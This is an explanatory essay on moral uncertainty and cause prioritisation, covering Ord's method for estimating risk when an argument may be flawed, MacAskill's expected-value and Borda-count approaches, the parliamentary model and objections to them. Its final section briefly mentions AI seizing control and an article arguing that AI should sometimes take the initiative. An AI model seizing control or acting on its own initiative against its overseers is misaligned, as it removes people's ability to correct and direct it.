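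A real case concerned strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Before an American particle collider opened, physicists calculated that the chance that it would produce a dangerous piece was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the calculation. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. Max Tegmark and Bostrom did find a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The physicists had overlooked the survivorship effect that Greenberg later raised with Ord. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it and still found the risk to be tiny.

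The method's weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, which nobody knows how to estimate. If that probability were one in a million in the example above, the total would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit this probability is the hardest to estimate. They recommend finding several independent arguments for safety, so that one can hold if another fails.

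The correction matters most for very low estimates, because almost any alternative is higher. It could raise or lower an estimate like Ord's 1 in 10 for AI. Someone who suspects the argument behind that figure is wrong may well have reason to lower it.

The same reasoning applies to Thorstad's objection. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the risk will stay at 1 in 6 forever, and gives a 1 percent chance to the best case in the table. The expected gain from removing this century's risk is

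0.99 × 1v + 0.01 × 1,667v ≈ 18v

so the unlikely case supplies nearly all the value. Thorstad grants that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils can make the value astronomical again, on many assumptions. The table's figures aren't enough for that, since a one-in-a-million chance of 1,667v is worth less than a hundredth of v. But if later centuries also become much more valuable, as they might if humanity spread through space, the product can be enormous.

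He answers that the objections add up. He told Pierson and Gibert that whenever he presents one, somebody says the case for longtermism would still hold, even if the objection takes eight or nine zeros off the value of the future. He agrees that the case would hold against each objection separately, but doubts that it would hold against all of them together.

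## Will MacAskill on acting without knowing which morality is right

Thorstad and his critics argue mostly about how dangerous future centuries will be. Someone could settle that question and still not know how much people born ten thousand years from now count compared with a child who will die of malaria this month. *Moral uncertainty (Will MacAskill)* (Galef, 2017) is about how to act on such doubts. Galef and MacAskill did not rank risks or discuss AI, which Ord later ranked first. Their conversation is relevant to cause prioritisation because, as MacAskill said, people have to set priorities before anyone has answered the moral questions.

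MacAskill had written his doctoral thesis on the subject, and he later developed it into a book with Ord and the philosopher Krister Bykvist. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members may know exactly how much the tax would cost people now and help people later, and still be unsure how to weigh one group against the other.

### The steak and the risotto

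MacAskill proposes to weigh moral views by how likely we think they are to be true, as people already do with uncertain facts. He imagines a diner choosing between a steak and a vegetarian risotto. She thinks animals probably don't matter morally, but has a 10 percent credence that they do. If she acted only on the more likely view, she would ignore that 10 percent. MacAskill thinks it should count, for the same reason that a driver should slow down at a blind corner even when the road is probably clear.

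Suppose she would enjoy the steak slightly more, a gain of 1 unit, and that if animals matter, eating it is a wrong worth −50. The expected value of choosing the steak over the risotto is then

1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4

so she should order the risotto, although she is 90 percent confident that there is nothing wrong with the steak. With these credences, the steak comes out ahead only if the possible wrong is less than ten times as large as the extra pleasure.

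MacAskill and his co-authors also describe a diner who would enjoy a vegetarian meal and a meat one equally. As long as she gives no credence to any view that favours the meat, she has nothing to lose by ordering the vegetarian meal, which is better on one view and no worse on the other. But if she thinks she might have a duty to support local farmers, she has to weigh the two against each other. The book criticises earlier writers for applying moral uncertainty to practical questions too simply.

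Galef asked what it could mean to be wrong about values. No instrument can show whether a cow's pain matters in the way a scale can show a steak's weight. MacAskill suggested asking what a person would believe after a very long period of unbiased reflection. On this test, having a 10 percent credence that animals matter roughly means having a 10 percent credence that one would believe it after such reflection.

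The test gives moral error a meaning even for people who doubt that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. It helps much less in choosing a number, because nobody can carry out the reflection, and two people might reflect for ten thousand years and still disagree.

There is better evidence that people should avoid being certain. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who said they were 98 percent sure were wrong about 30 percent of the time, and people who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong 13 percent of the time. Researchers could check the answers to those questions. For moral views, the book suggests looking at whether people change their minds. Someone who is 99 percent confident in utilitarianism and rejects it a year later was probably overconfident.

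### Pascal's Wager and infinite stakes

Galef wondered whether this was a version of Pascal's Wager. Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to live as a believer. Similarly, people might have to follow a moral theory just because it was extremely demanding, however unlikely it was to be true. Galef said she was uneasy about this reasoning, though she conceded that it had some force in the case of animals.

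The comparison doesn't fit the steak very well, because 10 percent is not a tiny probability. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. The comparison works much better for theories that almost nobody believes. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. For someone who gives that theory a one-in-a-million chance of being true, killing 10,000 insects by mowing a meadow would be as bad, in expected value, as taking a 1 percent chance of killing a person.

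Galef also raised absolutist views, on which lying is infinitely bad. With a 1 percent credence in such a view, the expected value of a lie is

0.01 × (−∞) + any finite benefit = −∞

A credence of one in a billion gives the same result, however implausible the view is. The calculation can also give no answer. If another view holds that letting an innocent person die is infinitely bad, and only a lie would save them, then lying and telling the truth both have an expected value of minus infinity.

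MacAskill granted that expected value theory handles infinities badly. The problem also arises outside morality, as in Pascal's wager, where the uncertainty is about whether God exists. It still leaves the diner without a reliable method if she gives any credence to an absolutist view, and MacAskill's argument against certainty makes it hard for her to rule out such a view completely.

### Putting moral views to a vote

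Finite stakes can be hard to compare too. A utilitarian would kill one person to save fifty, while someone who believes in strict rights would refuse. It isn't clear which view gives the choice higher stakes. Some theories may not even provide amounts to compare. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Immanuel Kant's ethics makes murder worse than lying, and lying worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. The philosopher Derek Parfit, to whom they dedicated the book, thought the problem of comparing theories was fatal to their approach.

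MacAskill proposes treating the choice as an election in which each moral view gets votes in proportion to one's credence in it. In the interview, he described someone with 59 percent credence in utilitarianism, 40 percent in virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express) and 1 percent in an absolutist view. The book recommends a voting method called the Borda count. With four options, each view gives 3 points to the option it ranks first, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last.

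Suppose the utilitarian ranking is A > B > C > D, the virtue ethicist's is C > B > D > A and the absolutist's is D > B > C > A. Multiplying the points by the credences gives these totals:

| Option | Utilitarian, 59% | Virtue ethics, 40% | Absolutist, 1% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 × 3 | 40 × 0 | 1 × 0 | 177 |
| B | 59 × 2 | 40 × 2 | 1 × 2 | 200 |
| C | 59 × 1 | 40 × 3 | 1 × 1 | 180 |
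| D | 59 × 0 | 40 × 1 | 1 × 3 | 43 |

B wins because it ranks second on every view, even though it ranks first on none. The absolutist view also can no longer determine the outcome by itself, because a 1 percent credence can add at most 3 points to any option, however terrible lying is on that view.

One of the book's cases shows the appeal of such a compromise. A judge is very confident that a man on trial for murder is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She has 35 percent credence in a utilitarian view on which she should convict him, 34 percent in a common-sense view that favours a retrial and 31 percent in a view on which she should acquit him. If she followed the likeliest view, she would convict a man she believes to be innocent, and the other two views rank conviction last. A retrial comes first or second on all three views, and it wins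 the Borda count with 134 points, against 96 for acquittal and 70 for conviction.

B's victory in the table is more debatable. Someone with those credences thinks it 59 percent likely that A is better than B, so A would beat B in a straight vote, and it would also beat C and D. MacAskill and colleagues compare this to a tennis tournament in which one player beats everyone, but always in a final-set tiebreak, while another loses narrowly to the first and beats all the others in straight sets. They admit it isn't obvious which player should win.

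They reject methods that always choose the first player because, under these methods, becoming more confident in a moral view can lead someone to an option that is worse according to that view. This never happens under the Borda count. In one of their cases, a military commander has four plans, and a method of the kind they reject selects plan D. She then hears new arguments for a moral view that ranks D above B, and when her credence in that view rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the method selects B instead.

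It has a different flaw, which the same table shows. If D turns out to be impossible, each view gives 2, 1 or 0 points to the remaining options, and the totals become 118 for A, 101 for B and 81 for C. A now wins instead of B, though nobody has learned anything new about either. A person could change what they ought to do just by thinking of another bad option. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this objection and a related one, that the result depends on how finely one divides the options.

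The Borda count also ignores how strongly a view favours one option over another, even when the view specifies this. For those cases, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed putting the views on a common scale by giving each the same variance, a measure of how widely its values are spread. This prevents a view from gaining influence just because its numbers are bigger.

### Galef's lottery

Galef suggested choosing at random, in proportion to one's credences. In the four-option example, the person would choose A with 59 percent probability, C with 40 percent and D with 1 percent. This method doesn't require comparing stakes, and over many decisions the person would follow each view about as often as their credence in it warrants. But the person would never choose B, the compromise, and the judge would convict the innocent man 35 percent of the time.

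Newberry and Ord use a similar lottery in a way that avoids this. They imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain, then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Because even a small party might win, the others have reason to offer it a compromise. The utilitarians in the example might agree to vote for B if the virtue ethicists did too, since that would remove a 40 percent chance of C.

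Newberry and Ord then remove the lottery but have the delegates bargain as though it will still decide the outcome. The option with the most votes wins, so one with almost no support can't win by luck. A real parliament would soon notice the deception, but imaginary delegates can be assumed to keep believing in the lottery.

A drawback of the parliament is that its decisions can be circular. If three equally likely views rank the options in different orders, it might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Newberry and Ord think this may be nearly unavoidable. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who showed that any way of handling uncertainty must either let tiny chances of enormous stakes dominate decisions, be too cautious about risk, or allow such circles.

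A donor can divide money between causes instead of drawing lots. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations in proportion to the donor's credence in the theories that recommend each charity. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. A donor with 60 percent credence in longtermism might give 60 percent to preventing extinction and the rest to malaria nets. A donor who maximised expected value could end up giving the whole sum to whichever cause came out slightly ahead.

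### Simply doing what is right

Some philosophers think that people should do what is right, and that being unsure what that is doesn't change what they should do. Galef and MacAskill dismissed this view in the interview, but it has a serious defence.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues that a good person cares about things like other people's suffering and keeping promises, and doesn't care about rightness as such. Someone who gives up steak only to avoid the risk of wrongdoing is thinking about morality in the abstract when they should be thinking about the cow. Huckleberry Finn's compassion leads him to help his friend escape from slavery, although he is convinced that helping is wrong. If he had weighed his options by his credences, he would have turned his friend in.

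MacAskill and colleagues consider this the strongest objection to taking moral uncertainty seriously. They reply that a good person can care both about suffering for its own sake and about doing right. Someone who comes to believe that an act is wrong should start to care about whatever makes it wrong, which is hard to explain if they don't care about wrongness itself. They also say that we can admire Huckleberry Finn's response to his friend and still see that he acted against his own moral beliefs. That is fair, but it means that a person can follow their method perfectly and still do something terrible.

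They have a better argument in the case of a doctor with two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee, and only one vial of the drug they need. The whole vial would give the woman a welfare of 50, because she would survive with a disability, or the chimpanzee a welfare of 100. Half each would give both of them 49. The doctor thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Giving the whole vial to either patient has an expected value of 50. Splitting it has an expected value of

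0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × (49 + 49) = 73.5

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, so a doctor determined to do the right act would never choose it. But giving it all to one patient means an even chance of doing something very wrong. Weatherson's side could say that a doctor who splits the drug acts wrongly but has a good excuse. That may be the right way to judge her afterwards, but it doesn't help her decide how to use the drug.

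### Uncertainty without end

The doctor might also doubt that expected value is the right way to deal with moral uncertainty. If she uses another rule to handle that doubt, she can doubt that rule too, and so on forever. MacAskill left this regress unsolved in the interview.

Three years later, MacAskill and colleagues give a partial answer in the book. They point out that even if people could be uncertain at any given level, they might not be able to be uncertain at every level at once. Human minds are limited, and it is already hard to say what uncertainty at the fourth level would mean. So they suggest going up to a level at which one has no doubts and following the rule there.

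This ensures that ordinary people will reach an answer, but it may not be a good one, since a person might have no doubts at the fourth level only because they have never thought about it. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their rule cannot help someone with doubts at every level. They add that their critics have the same problem, since anyone who believes that some choices are more rational than others can be uncertain about what makes them so.

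### MacAskill's later views on AI

MacAskill turned to AI after the 2017 episode. On the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast, he discussed how to align AI systems when nobody is sure which moral views are right. By 2025 he was a researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to manage the transition to superintelligent AI. That year he explained to 80,000 Hours why he now worked only on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. He said that even as a moral philosopher, he had "no clue" what a good society would look like once people shared it with trillions of far more capable AI systems.

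In February 2026, he told Wiblin that people shouldn't aim for one particular utopia, because they don't know enough about which future would be best. Locking in today's best guess for ever might also lock in mistakes that nobody can see yet. A society that had built its values permanently into its most powerful AI systems might have no way to change them, unlike a diner who wrongly gives up steak and can order one tomorrow. MacAskill also argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor building it.

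Forethought's *William MacAskill* lists his articles from March 2026, including one on why AI systems' character matters and another arguing that AI should sometimes take the initiative in doing good. The same month, he discussed the danger of concentrated AI power with the podcaster Sam Harris in *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (Harris, 2026).

MacAskill still supports other causes. In November 2025, he told Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that money can help people in extreme poverty 100 or even 1,000 times as much as it helps people in rich countries. He recommended GiveWell to listeners who wanted to give to global health, and Giving What We Can to those who also wanted to support work on animal welfare or catastrophic risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

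By October 2026 he was thinking about how AI might change philanthropy. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), he and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed whether donors should pay for AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would rapidly accelerate its own development. They also discussed which problems would remain even if AI never seized control, and why wealthy donors should consider letting other people give away much of their money.
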